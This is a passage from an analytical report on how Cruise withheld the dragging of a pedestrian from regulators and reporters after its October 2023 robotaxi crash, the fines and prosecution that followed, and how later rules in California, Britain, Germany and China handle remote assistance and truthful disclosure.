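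The CPUC asked Cruise for more information on 5 October, and Cruise replied on the 19th, the deadline. Cruise attached the full video, but its written answer described the pullover without saying that a person was under the car. The commission held that a company can mislead it by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally. Cruise later settled the case for $112,500 (Chiem, 2024, *GM's Cruise To Pay Calif. $112K Fine Over Robotaxi Crash*).

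The city briefing went differently because the connection worked. A fire department official noticed that the car had stopped and then moved, and asked to see the video again. Another official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the video, and one described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning".

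Viewers could therefore see the movement in a clear copy of the video, as Cruise had assumed. Cruise's plan to rely on the video failed with NHTSA and the DMV because the picture was poor and Cruise did not explain what was missing. The poor connection is a weaker explanation for what happened afterwards, since Cruise knew about the problem by 11 am and had the rest of the day to telephone both agencies.

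### The version for the press

Cruise kept giving journalists a false description of the crash for hours after learning that it was false. Shortly after midnight, before they knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, its communications staff wrote a note for reporters saying that "the AV came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". They kept giving reporters that statement well into the afternoon of 3 October, after senior leaders had discussed what really happened. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published versions of it.

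The car did stop, for less than a tenth of a second. A reader would naturally have understood that it stopped and stayed there.

At the 6:45 am meeting, senior leaders decided to keep the published statement. According to one participant, they reasoned that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited the statement. The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of news stories and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Reporters could watch the 21-second video on a shared screen but could not have a copy.

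On 5 October, a Forbes reporter told Cruise that a city supervisor had said the car dragged the woman at least 20 feet. Cruise decided not to answer the reporter. Forbes published the claim the next day, in what was apparently the first public report of the dragging. Cruise withdrew the "complete stop" line on 13 October, when a company lawyer objected to it. It publicly acknowledged the dragging on 24 October, the day the DMV suspended its driverless permits.

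Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, calls Cruise's treatment of reporters the "undeniably egregious part" of the affair. There is less doubt about it than about the briefings of officials, because Cruise did not try to play the full video for journalists and so could not blame a bad internet connection for what they missed.

### Three written reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's rules at the time required a report within one day of a serious crash and an updated one after ten days. Cruise filed both, and a third about a month after the crash. NHTSA asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" on the form. In the first two reports, Cruise described the Nissan hitting the woman and its own car hitting her, but left out the pullover and the dragging.

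The paralegal who drafted the one-day report said he didn't know that the Cruise car had dragged the woman. At 11:30 am on 3 October he sent the draft for approval to Fenrick, another company lawyer and the communications director. They had "launching" changed to "deflected" in the description of how the Nissan knocked the woman in front of the Cruise car, and removed a line saying the car had no damage. None of them suggested adding the dragging, although Fenrick had called it the biggest issue that morning and the other lawyer had just noted that NHTSA's video had cut out. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 pm, about an hour after sending the agency the full video.

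In its report, Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission partly to lawyers who gave the paralegal "little oversight". Koopman points out that messages quoted in that report show Fenrick and the communications director approving the draft. Since both reviewed the draft, a lack of supervision explains little about this first omission.

Some employees told investigators that they understood the narrative to cover only the collision. The company lawyer later drafted a similar defence for a staff meeting, saying that the report's purpose was to notify NHTSA of a crash and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video. The form's wording contradicts the claim about the report's scope, and the lawyer's own message after the briefing contradicts the claim about the video.

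The ten-day report, filed on 10 October, is a better example of poor supervision. Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything had changed, and he needed approval only if he made an update. He asked colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the incident database, found no updates, and told NHTSA there were none. The contractor's photographs had been in that database for a week, and Forbes had already published the story.

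Cruise corrected its account in its third report, filed on 3 November. General Motors had urged it to, and Bleich told staff to be "complete and accurate". The company lawyer still thought the dragging could wait for a recall report Cruise was preparing. In the third report, Cruise wrote that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary", but did not give the distance.

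By then NHTSA had held the full video for a month and opened an investigation, so the reports did not leave its investigators uninformed for long. The reports still mattered because NHTSA publishes them, and anyone relying on the first two would have learned only that the car hit a pedestrian and braked. Quinn Emanuel recommended that both a regulatory lawyer and a senior safety official or engineer approve every such report in future.

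### Why Cruise kept quiet

Quinn Emanuel's explanation begins with the early news stories, which blamed the Cruise car and did not mention the Nissan. The fire department had announced that it found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle, which was true but left out the first collision. Cruise counted 165 pieces of press coverage and more than 2,500 social media mentions, its highest total for any incident. Senior staff wrote that they were "under siege" and "drowning".

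Cruise had a reasonable complaint, since the 14-second video showed the Nissan hitting the pedestrian first. But the company had settled on that message before it learned of the dragging, and kept to it afterwards. The talking points for the DMV, for instance, included 11 expected questions with answers but no plan to raise the dragging.

Poor coordination made this worse. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but staff reportedly abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people passed through the online war room, and nobody was clearly in charge. Different teams briefed different agencies without sharing information with each other. Vogt and the chief operating officer closed the war room less than 24 hours after the crash, which dismayed some staff.

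Wood and Fenrick both knew about the dragging and attended the NHTSA and DMV briefings, but neither mentioned it. Disorganisation can explain why Bleich or the paralegal did not know about the dragging, but not this omission. Wood and Fenrick were following a company habit of playing a video and waiting for questions, which left officials to notice what Cruise already considered its main problem.

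The firm also found an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Before the city briefing, the head of government affairs wrote that a transport official was "only capable of looking for fault on us". When NHTSA announced its investigation, Cruise staff prepared to call such inquiries "punitive" and to complain that the agency had not asked for more information. Some employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

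At midday, Cruise's engineers showed senior leaders a chart of the car's second movement and asked whether to ground the fleet. Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and kept the cars running. Nobody at Cruise went back to NHTSA or the DMV to explain the chart.

### How far to trust the report

Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise hired Exponent. Cruise and General Motors had a strong interest in a finding of bad judgement rather than deceit, and Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Koopman recommends assuming that both firms' reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

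Much of the report is still very damaging to Cruise, which waived legal privilege to publish it. The messages and meeting notes the firm quotes are the most reliable part, because most of them date from before Cruise hired the firm. The firm's conclusions about what people intended are less certain, because they rest partly on what employees said later, when their jobs and reputations were at risk.

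Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators. It took the DMV's and CPUC's versions of events from documents, while Cruise's employees could explain themselves at length. San Francisco said in SFMTA's *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024) that the two reports were not an "accurate or complete accounting", though it did not list the errors. It also objected to the firm citing Cruise's briefing of the city as evidence of the company's good faith. At that briefing, city officials had to notice the car's movement themselves before Cruise would discuss it.

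General Motors is almost absent from the account. Smith noticed that the firm quotes Cruise's internal discussions in detail but none from General Motors, even though the parent company pressed for the corrected NHTSA report. He also criticised the heavy redactions in Exponent's annex, which hide even the number of cameras on the car. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and readers cannot check much of its reasoning.

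Quinn Emanuel's investigation also lacks accounts from some of the most useful witnesses. The firm did not learn until after Cruise's mass layoffs in December about the two remote assistants who had described the bumps and the pullover. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. The firm also failed to interview four contractors who had been at the scene. Another remote agent on duty that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had asked them about the crash.

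## The penalties against Cruise and the dispute over intent

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in fines for what it failed to tell officials about the crash of 2 October 2023. It also lost its California permits and its chief executive, and General Motors closed its robotaxi business 14 months after the crash. In January 2024, Cruise's own law firm found no proof that the company meant to mislead regulators, but in November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false report with intent to affect a federal investigation.

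| Official action | Date | Main ground | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends two permits | 24 October 2023 | Unsafe cars, and failure to disclose the pullover manoeuvre | None |
| Cruise recalls the software of 950 cars | 7 November 2023 | Safety defect | None |
| CPUC accepts a settlement | 20 June 2024 | No full account of the crash for 15 days | $112,500 |
| NHTSA and Cruise sign a consent order | 26 September 2024 | Two incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
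| Justice Department defers prosecution | 14 November 2024 | False record in a federal investigation | $500,000 |

### The DMV suspension and the recall

The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but not its permit for testing with a test driver, according to the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit because it had decided that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information by failing to disclose the pullover manoeuvre (*Order of Suspension*, 2023). In a companion order, the California DMV (2023) reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might respond to a crash in the same dangerous way, and that the omission had made it harder to judge whether they would.

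The DMV imposed no fine and set no end date for the suspension. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and it could request a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. The DMV's action also automatically suspended Cruise's authority from the CPUC to carry passengers in driverless cars.

The recall concerned only how the software reacted after a collision. Cruise stated that its update would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. NHTSA had opened its investigation to examine the broader question of whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians. It analysed data that included 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions, and in each the car had acted to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations, and made no finding on the broader question.

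### The CPUC settlement

On 1 December 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) issued an order to show cause, which required Cruise to explain why it should not be punished. The *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) accused Cruise of failing to give a full account for 15 days and of misleading the public in a blog post of 24 October, which claimed the company had "proactively shared information" with regulators.

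Cruise offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. The judge, Robert Mason, refused mediation because Cruise was the only party to the case and would be "negotiating against and with itself" (California Public Utilities Commission (2024)). He also asked why Cruise should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days, a total of $112,500, and Cruise raised its offer.

Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum the CPUC could impose. But the commission's order also cited a law that allows fines of up to $100,000 per offence, with each day counted as a separate offence. Over 15 days that comes to $1.5 million, the possible fine Fortune (2024) had reported. The law covers public utilities and applies only where no other penalty exists, so Cruise could have argued that the lower limit applied to a taxi service.

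San Francisco opposed the settlement. SFMTA wanted Cruise to acknowledge what had happened. It also wanted the commission to decide whether the company had broken its rules and to set standards for handing over complete video and audio. It complained that the settlement did not address public access to the reports Cruise was offering.

A hearing would have tested the commission's weak inference from the DMV's suspension that Cruise had broken a reporting requirement. The DMV rule the commission cited concerns unreasonable risk during testing. Mason accepted the modified settlement on 20 June 2024 (California Public Utilities Commission, *Monthly Activity Report*, 2024). He said this would let staff focus on overseeing Cruise instead of on "potentially protracted litigation" (quoted in Hope, *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response*, 2024).

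The settlement required Cruise to send collision reports to the CPUC and NHTSA at the same time. It also required monthly reports of every case in which a Cruise car entered a minimal risk condition and held up traffic, according to The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back*.

### NHTSA's consent order

A consent order is a settlement that an agency issues as a binding order and can enforce in court. The company avoids a contested case and often admits no liability. In its *Consent Order*, NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its first two crash reports and left it out of both. Cruise agreed to the terms but did not admit in the order that this allegation was true.

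NHTSA did not explain how it reached $1.5 million. Cruise corrected its account 31 days after the first report and 23 days after the second. At the current maximum of $27,874 a day for each violation, the combined 54 days come to almost exactly $1.5 million. The penalty may therefore have been close to the legal limit for those two reports.

In exchange, NHTSA released Cruise from further civil penalties over any report it had filed under the Standing General Order up to that date. The release covered four reports on other, low-speed crashes, which Cruise had amended after a review to add detail about what the ADS did.

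Cruise also accepted closer supervision than the Standing General Order imposes on other companies. Every 90 days it had to report:

- how many vehicles it ran and how far they drove in each postal area, with or without a test driver
- software updates likely to affect the driving
- known traffic violations, including those for which the police issued no citation
- its safety benchmarks, including any that would require it to reduce operations.

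Managers from General Motors were to attend quarterly meetings with NHTSA. The order ran for two years, and NHTSA could extend it for a third year. Cruise's first report on its operations was due on 25 November 2024. On 10 December, General Motors announced that it was withdrawing from robotaxis, which left NHTSA little to supervise.

### The criminal charge

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but put it on hold under conditions the company agrees to meet. They ask the court to dismiss the charge if the company complies and can prosecute if it doesn't. General Motors itself had signed one in 2015, when it forfeited $900 million over charges that included a scheme to conceal facts from NHTSA (Justice Department).

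The Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes the charge against Cruise as providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" NHTSA's investigation. The charge centred on the one-day report. Cruise admitted it and accepted responsibility. Besides the fine, Cruise agreed to cooperate with investigators, set up a safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year for three years.

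Prosecutors announced no charges against individuals. They credited Cruise for publishing its internal investigation, sharing privileged documents and making witnesses available. They also noted that the employees Cruise had identified as responsible no longer worked there. Courthouse News called the punishment relatively light and attributed the leniency to this cooperation.

### The securities inquiry and the investors' lawsuit

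The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, was also investigating Cruise's handling of the crash, according to Axios' *Cruise discloses federal probes* (2024). The SEC does not appear to have announced any charge, settlement or decision to close the case. It often closes inquiries without an announcement, so the lack of one is not evidence for or against Cruise.

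General Motors shareholders filed a separate lawsuit in December 2023. The company's share price had fallen 2.2% on news of the DMV's suspension and another 4.6% two days later, when Cruise paused its operations nationwide (The D&O Diary (2023)).

In March 2025 the judge, Shalina Kumar, let part of the investors' case go ahead. She found it plausible that Cruise and its co-founder had misdirected investors "to cover up the truth" about the crash, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM's Cruise Must Battle Investors' Driverless Vehicle Claims* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true, so her ruling did not establish that a cover-up took place. Kumar rejected the argument that the words "fully driverless" had misled investors into thinking no humans were involved.

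General Motors later persuaded the court to dismiss the remaining claims against it and its officers, according to its law firm, Paul, Weiss (*GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action*, 2026). The lawsuit was still active in June 2026, when investors asked to proceed as a class (Law360, *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*, 2023), presumably against the Cruise defendants.

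### Where the accounts of intent conflict

Most of the official findings are compatible with Quinn Emanuel's, because they concern different statements or apply different legal tests.

The DMV accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pullover manoeuvre, but did not allege a motive. Quinn Emanuel agreed that nobody had told the department about it. The two disagreed about which video Cruise played, but resolving that factual dispute would not settle what Cruise intended. Intent was irrelevant under the CPUC's rule against misleading the commission, as Cruise conceded at a hearing in February 2024, according to SFMTA.

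NHTSA went further by asserting that Cruise knew about the dragging, but knowing about it does not prove an intention to deceive. A lawyer who knew might leave it out of a report because the agency already has the video.

Prosecutors partly supported Cruise's account of its briefing to NHTSA, accepting that employees had tried to show the full video and that technical problems had cut off the part that showed the dragging. This fits Quinn Emanuel's finding that Cruise planned to let officials see what had happened. The law firm still harshly criticized that plan, blaming a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure (Fortune (2024)).

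The accounts conflict over the one-day report. Quinn Emanuel attributed the omission in it partly to poor supervision of the paralegal who drafted the report. But prosecutors charged Cruise with an offence that requires intent, and Cruise admitted it, so carelessness alone cannot explain the omission.

The way the law treats companies may explain part of the difference. Federal courts can generally attribute an employee's intent to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The paralegal's ignorance would therefore not clear Cruise if someone who reviewed his draft had the necessary intent. Prosecutors did not publicly identify anyone with that intent.

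The word "influence" in the charge may matter too. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the report, so it could hardly have expected to hide the dragging from the agency. Somebody could still have wanted the written record to emphasise the Nissan. That is speculation, but it is consistent with Quinn Emanuel's finding that Cruise's leaders were "fixated" on correcting the press coverage (Cruise).

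Cruise's admission deserves more weight than its law firm's conclusion about this report, because Cruise made it against its own interest and prosecutors had seen some privileged documents. But it is weaker evidence than a trial verdict, because no court heard the witnesses and a company facing prosecution has good reason to accept a $500,000 fine even if it thinks it might win. The public evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that Cruise intended to show regulators the video, learned that NHTSA had missed the crucial part, and then filed a report that left it out. It does not establish which employee meant to influence the investigation.

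### What Cruise's silence cost

The fines were very small compared with the cost of the business. General Motors expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving robotaxis, according to *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development* (Panday, 2024). That is about $2.7 million a day, so the three fines totaled less than one day's savings. Cruise also reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million to $12 million, but presumably to compensate her for her injuries rather than to penalize the company's failure to disclose.

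All three fines were for what Cruise told officials or left out. The recall was for a software defect, which would have existed no matter how honest the company had been.

The causes of the senior staff departures are less clear. Kyle Vogt and the chief product officer, Daniel Kan, resigned in November 2023 (Autoblog (2023)), while Cruise was under pressure over the crash and its own conduct. The company fired nine executives over the October crash, according to Lincoln Daily News' *California regulator to hold hearing on GM self-driving unit Cruise*. It also laid off about a quarter of its workforce as General Motors reduced its ambitions, so those job losses were a less direct result of the crash.

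The DMV suspended Cruise both because the pullover manoeuvre was dangerous and because the company had not fully disclosed it. Since the danger was one of the grounds, a full account on 3 October might have brought the suspension three weeks earlier. But Cruise filed a recall with a software remedy about five weeks after the crash, and if the software had been the only problem, the DMV might have let the cars return fairly soon. Cruise's failure to disclose the manoeuvre gave the department another reason to keep them off the road, which a software update could not fix.

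The closure is less directly connected to the disclosure failure. Hope reported that by June 2024 Cruise had resumed testing in Phoenix, Dallas and Houston, and General Motors had committed another $850 million. Six months later General Motors gave up, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market. Those reasons would have existed without the crash, but the suspension made them more pressing by keeping Cruise out of San Francisco while Waymo grew. General Motors also had an interest in giving a commercial explanation instead of an embarrassing one.

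In February 2025 General Motors took full ownership of Cruise and began moving its technology into Super Cruise, GM's hands-free driver assistance system (General Motors, *GM acquires full ownership of Cruise*, 2025). Cruise's silence probably reduced its chances of survival, but there is no good evidence that candour would have saved the business.

### Does punishment teach candour?

Other companies could take Cruise's losses as a warning to be honest. Whether they do depends on how much worse a company fares by hiding a crash than by disclosing it.

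Suppose disclosing a bad crash would cost a company $100 million in lost business. If it hides the crash and a regulator finds out, it loses the same $100 million and pays $2 million in fines. On average, concealment is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above 98%. Now suppose discovery would cost $1 billion, because the regulator no longer trusts the company and keeps its cars off the road for much longer. Disclosure is then cheaper once the chance of discovery exceeds 10%. In this example, the longer suspension is the deterrent, and the fines barely affect the decision.

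Cruise's experience is therefore a strong warning only if other companies believe that honesty would have spared it most of the suspension. The DMV did not say how it would have treated a candid company. Waymo reported the Santa Monica crash and kept operating while NHTSA investigated, but the comparison is loose because the child's injuries were minor. A candid company whose car had dragged someone might have been treated much more harshly than Waymo.

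Large penalties may not be enough to prevent concealment. Eight years after General Motors paid $900 million in 2015, its subsidiary Cruise left essential facts out of a report to the same agency. But Cruise had its own managers, and nobody can know how many concealments the earlier penalty prevented.

Companies could also learn to disclose only what the law requires. The prosecution was based on a written form with a specific instruction. The CPUC objected to a blog post that Cruise did not have to publish, and the DMV cited what Cruise had left out of a meeting the morning after the crash. No authority fined Cruise for the false account it gave reporters. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should fill in the required forms accurately, avoid early briefings and tell the press nothing. Regulators would then learn less in the first hours after a crash. NHTSA, for example, had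 the full video on 3 October because Cruise had briefed it that day.

Cruise got into trouble for what it left out of its briefings, so its case is not a reason for companies to disclose less. The CPUC's rule covers omissions as well as false statements, which makes a partial account risky even when nobody asks the right question. Saying little is safe only where no rule requires a full account, as with the request rates that seven companies withheld from Senator Markey in 2026. Their refusal is consistent with companies disclosing the minimum, but they also had commercial reasons for it, and nothing links it to Cruise's punishment.

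In the criminal settlement, Cruise earned leniency largely for cooperating after it learned that the government was investigating. This encourages companies to be open once they are caught, but gives them less reason to correct a report beforehand. To encourage early correction, the government would need to be clearly more lenient than it was with Cruise when a company reports its own omission before a regulator notices.

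## Rules on remote staffing and truthful disclosure since Cruise

California's rules of 28 April 2026 set standards for remote assistants and give the DMV new ways to question a company and restrict its fleet. They do not limit how many vehicles one assistant may cover. Several of the rules address faults that the Cruise case exposed, but a company could comply with them and still repeat some of Cruise's mistakes.

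### Who may do the work in California

California regulates remote drivers much more closely than remote assistants. Under the DMV's adopted rules, an assistant needs a valid driving licence and training on the automated driving system, the company's tools and when to escalate a problem. The company must certify assistants for each type of request and may send them only requests of those types. Waymo told Markey in February that it already did this.

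A remote driver also needs an individual permit from the DMV. Applicants must have held a licence for three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. A conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years disqualifies them.

The California DMV originally proposed permits for remote assistants too, and San Francisco's agencies supported the idea. The DMV dropped the proposal after companies argued that assistants do not perform the driving task. It also said that permits would be a burden because assistants often change jobs.

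The California DMV told a legislative committee that remote assistants can hold foreign licences, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so Waymo can keep using its staff in the Philippines. A 2024 draft of the regulations would have required all remote staff to work in California. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, opposed this requirement in *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), arguing that it had no apparent safety benefit and that companies could not operate nationally if every state copied it.

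The rules on fatigue do not cover most remote staff. A company must explain how it will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, and those who drive heavy trucks may drive at most 11 hours in a 14-hour period. The section on assistants does not mention fatigue or working hours, although Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts.

### The limit that California considered

The California DMV's 2024 *Request for Informal Feedback on Proposed Draft Regulatory Language for Autonomous Vehicles* came closer to a staffing limit than the adopted rule does. Under the draft, each company would have had to assess the maximum number of vehicles that a remote driver or assistant could safely monitor, and report that number to the DMV. The adopted rule requires only a description of how the company decides how many assistants it needs at a given time, so the DMV gets no number it could enforce.

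SFMTA complained in 2025 that the proposed rules on remote driving included no staff-to-vehicle ratio, no limit on delay and no equipment standards. The proposed rules also did not prohibit one remote driver from operating several vehicles at once. The adopted section on remote drivers has the same gaps.

California's SB 1246, a bill from the 2025–26 session, would set a staffing ratio for passenger services. According to the Legislature's analysis, it would also require remote staff to work in the United States and hold a California licence. That would exclude Waymo's Philippine staff and any of its assistants in Arizona and Michigan who have only a local licence.

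### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

Since 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law, AB 1777, has required robotaxi companies to certify that they answer emergency services within 30 seconds, both on a dedicated hotline and through a voice link on the vehicle. The person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle, and the remote staff must be able to immobilise it or have it moved. These duties apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds, so they do not cover Aurora's trucks.

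The rule addresses the failure of Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut. However, companies certify their own compliance, and SFMTA pointed out that they do not have to submit data on how often they meet the standard. The DMV could check cheaply by making unannounced calls at busy times.

A fast answer may also be of limited use when several cars are in the way. In another letter, SFMTA described a crash scene where up to five or six driverless cars had lined up near an overturned vehicle. Firefighters could not quickly confirm that each one would stay still, so they had to put up barriers to protect themselves and their patients.

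Emergency officials can also order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. A company has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to get out, and a stuck car cannot leave. Cities also need to plan ahead, because a company has 30 business days to set up the system after an agency asks to use it.

The 30-second limit covers calls from emergency workers, not requests from the cars. Under this rule, a robotaxi can wait indefinitely at a dark junction for a remote assistant's answer.

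### Getting the facts from a company

Under the California DMV's deployment rules, the department can send a company a Preliminary Information Notice about any incident, including one it learns of from a credible public report. The department can ask for a description, the contributing factors, video and a list of similar incidents. A second procedure, the Request for Information, covers more substantial questions.

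The 2024 draft gave companies 24 to 72 hours to answer the first kind of request and ten days for the second. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that answering within 24 hours could require dozens of staff around the world. The adopted rules call for a good-faith effort to answer within "a reasonable time", which the DMV can shorten if there may be an imminent hazard.

A company can lose its permit if it does not respond or if any submission includes misleading information. The DMV could already suspend a company for misrepresenting safety information, and did so with Cruise. The main improvement is the written question and answer, which would leave less room for a dispute like the one over which video Cruise played.

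The DMV still has to ask a question that covers the relevant facts. If it asked a company to describe everything its car did from 30 seconds before a crash until someone towed it away, an answer that didn't mention that the car had dragged someone would clearly be misleading. But the rules do not explicitly require a company to volunteer that fact at an early briefing, before any request or crash report.

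Companies must store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, but the rule sets no minimum for the period after it, when Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian. The DMV can ask for later video if the company has it.

Police notices of noncompliance also rely on the company's honesty. At a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The California State Assembly noted that police do not have to send the DMV their own copy and that the notice carries no specified penalty.

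| Fault in the Cruise case | What the 2026 rules change | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise filed no collision report with the DMV | Deployed vehicles need one too | The company may have five days to file |
| Officials did not hear about the dragging | The DMV can demand a written account and video | No explicit duty to volunteer it earlier |
| The car moved before remote staff could assess the scene | Assistants must be able to stop a car and keep it stopped | The car does not have to wait for them |
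| Cruise's teams did not share what they knew | The safety case must describe how news of a crash is passed on | The company designs its own process |

The last change comes from the safety case requirements in the California DMV's January draft. A written description of a response plan would not have been enough at Cruise, where staff reportedly abandoned the plan they had. The draft would also require companies to explain how they test their plans, which could be more useful than a description if the DMV checks the results.

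### Restrictions short of suspension

Before 2026, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. In August 2023, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV had to persuade the company to halve its fleet, according to the California State Assembly.

The DMV can now order such a cut itself. It can also reduce a company's operating area or hours, or require a test driver or support worker in the car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard. A company under an immediate restriction can get a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, though the restriction stays in force meanwhile.

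In November 2026, the DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways to deal with the cars entering construction zones. The ban shows the advantage of a partial restriction, since the department addressed the problem without shutting down the whole taxi service.

Partial restrictions could also encourage honesty, because a company that expects to be barred from freeways for a few weeks has less reason to hide a bad crash than one that expects a full suspension.

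### No federal rule for remote assistance

No federal rule sets requirements for remote assistants' training, licensing, staffing levels or response times. Markey's proposals and the other automated vehicle bills before Congress are not law. The federal safety rulemaking reported in July 2026 would bind companies only after it produced a final rule, which might not cover remote assistants.

Congress has struggled to pass a national framework before. The House approved one, the SELF DRIVE Act, in 2017, but it never became law.

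NHTSA can still address remote assistance through its authority over defects. It asked Waymo about the role of its remote assistants in the school bus incidents, and it might treat a system that too readily accepts wrong answers from assistants as defective. Federal prosecutors can also charge a company for filing a false crash report, as they did with Cruise. But officials can usually use these powers only after something has gone wrong, and the powers do not set how many people a company must have on duty.

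### Britain's offences for withholding safety information

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses truthful disclosure more directly than California's rules do. Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or withholds safety information that it must provide. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years if the information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

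Under such a law, a case over Cruise's one-day report would have depended less on intent. Cruise would have had to show that its checks were adequate, which would have been difficult because a lawyer who reviewed the draft already knew about the dragging. The longer sentence would probably not have applied, since the woman's injuries came before the report. The offence might also not cover an informal briefing if the law did not require the company to provide the information.

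The Act leaves most details of remote staffing to regulations. A vehicle without a responsible person on board will need a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act does not count a vehicle as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore cannot rely on a continuous monitor to make up for an automated driving system that is unsafe on its own.

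The British government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to know whether the offences make companies more candid.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. This person's job is close to a remote assistant's, but the law describes the decisions in more detail:

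1. When the car cannot continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
2. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are good enough and it would not endanger anyone.
3. The car must check any manoeuvre the supervisor gives it. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse and reach a minimal risk condition.

German law requires the supervisor to be able to switch the system off, and to contact passengers immediately if the car stops in a minimal risk condition. The supervisor must have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, but the law does not set a number of vehicles per supervisor or require constant monitoring. An engineer may understand the system better than other staff, but would not necessarily be better at spotting a school bus's stop arm.

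The duty to refuse dangerous manoeuvres makes the American companies' assurance a legal requirement. Like the assurance, the duty works only if the car recognises the danger, a weakness that the Austin school bus case exposed.

Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025 as a five-year trial. The person at the remote controls counts as the driver.

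### China's ratio of one to three

The 2023 trial guidelines from China's Ministry of Transport allow fully automated taxis to operate with nobody on board if the city government agrees, but require at least one remote safety operator for every three vehicles.

At that ratio, Waymo's February fleet of 3,000 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. With roughly four employees for each position, it would have needed about 4,000 employees. The jobs may differ, because some Chinese remote operators can also take over the driving. A limit of three vehicles may be sensible for someone who has to watch and intervene, but too strict for someone who only answers occasional questions.

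### A fixed ratio or a maximum wait

A performance standard would regulate the result instead of the number of staff. It might require an assistant to start handling every request within 60 seconds, even if a tenth of the fleet sent requests at once.

In a fleet of 3,000, that means 300 simultaneous requests. If each takes 20 seconds, one assistant can start four in time, at 0, 20, 40 and 60 seconds, so the company needs 75 assistants. If each request takes a minute, an assistant can start only two in time, so the company needs 150. If all 3,000 cars need help at once and each request takes 20 seconds, the company needs 750. China's ratio would require 1,000 people in all three cases.

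| Rule | What the company would have to measure | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency response rule | Time to answer emergency workers | How long cars wait for assistants |
| China's staffing ratio | Vehicles and remote staff on duty | How quickly and accurately staff respond |
| Germany's supervisor rules | Staff qualifications and whether cars reject dangerous manoeuvres | Whether there are enough supervisors in a surge |
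| Britain's disclosure offences | Whether safety information is accurate and complete | How many staff are on duty |
| A maximum wait in a surge | Request numbers, handling times and the longest wait | Whether the answers are right |

Companies have a good argument against a fixed ratio. If better software halves the number of requests, a ratio still requires the same number of staff, so the company saves nothing on remote assistance by improving its cars. A ratio also doesn't account for how much work the assistants' tools save them.

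Critics still have reasons to want a staffing ratio. An inspector can check it by counting the people in a room, but usually needs the company's own logs to check waiting times. A ratio also provides spare staff for emergencies that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo might have passed a test with a mild surge before December 2025 and still fallen behind in the power cut.

A maximum wait could also encourage rushed answers or cars that request help too rarely, so a regulator would need to measure the accuracy of answers and how long cars are stopped in traffic, as well as the wait.

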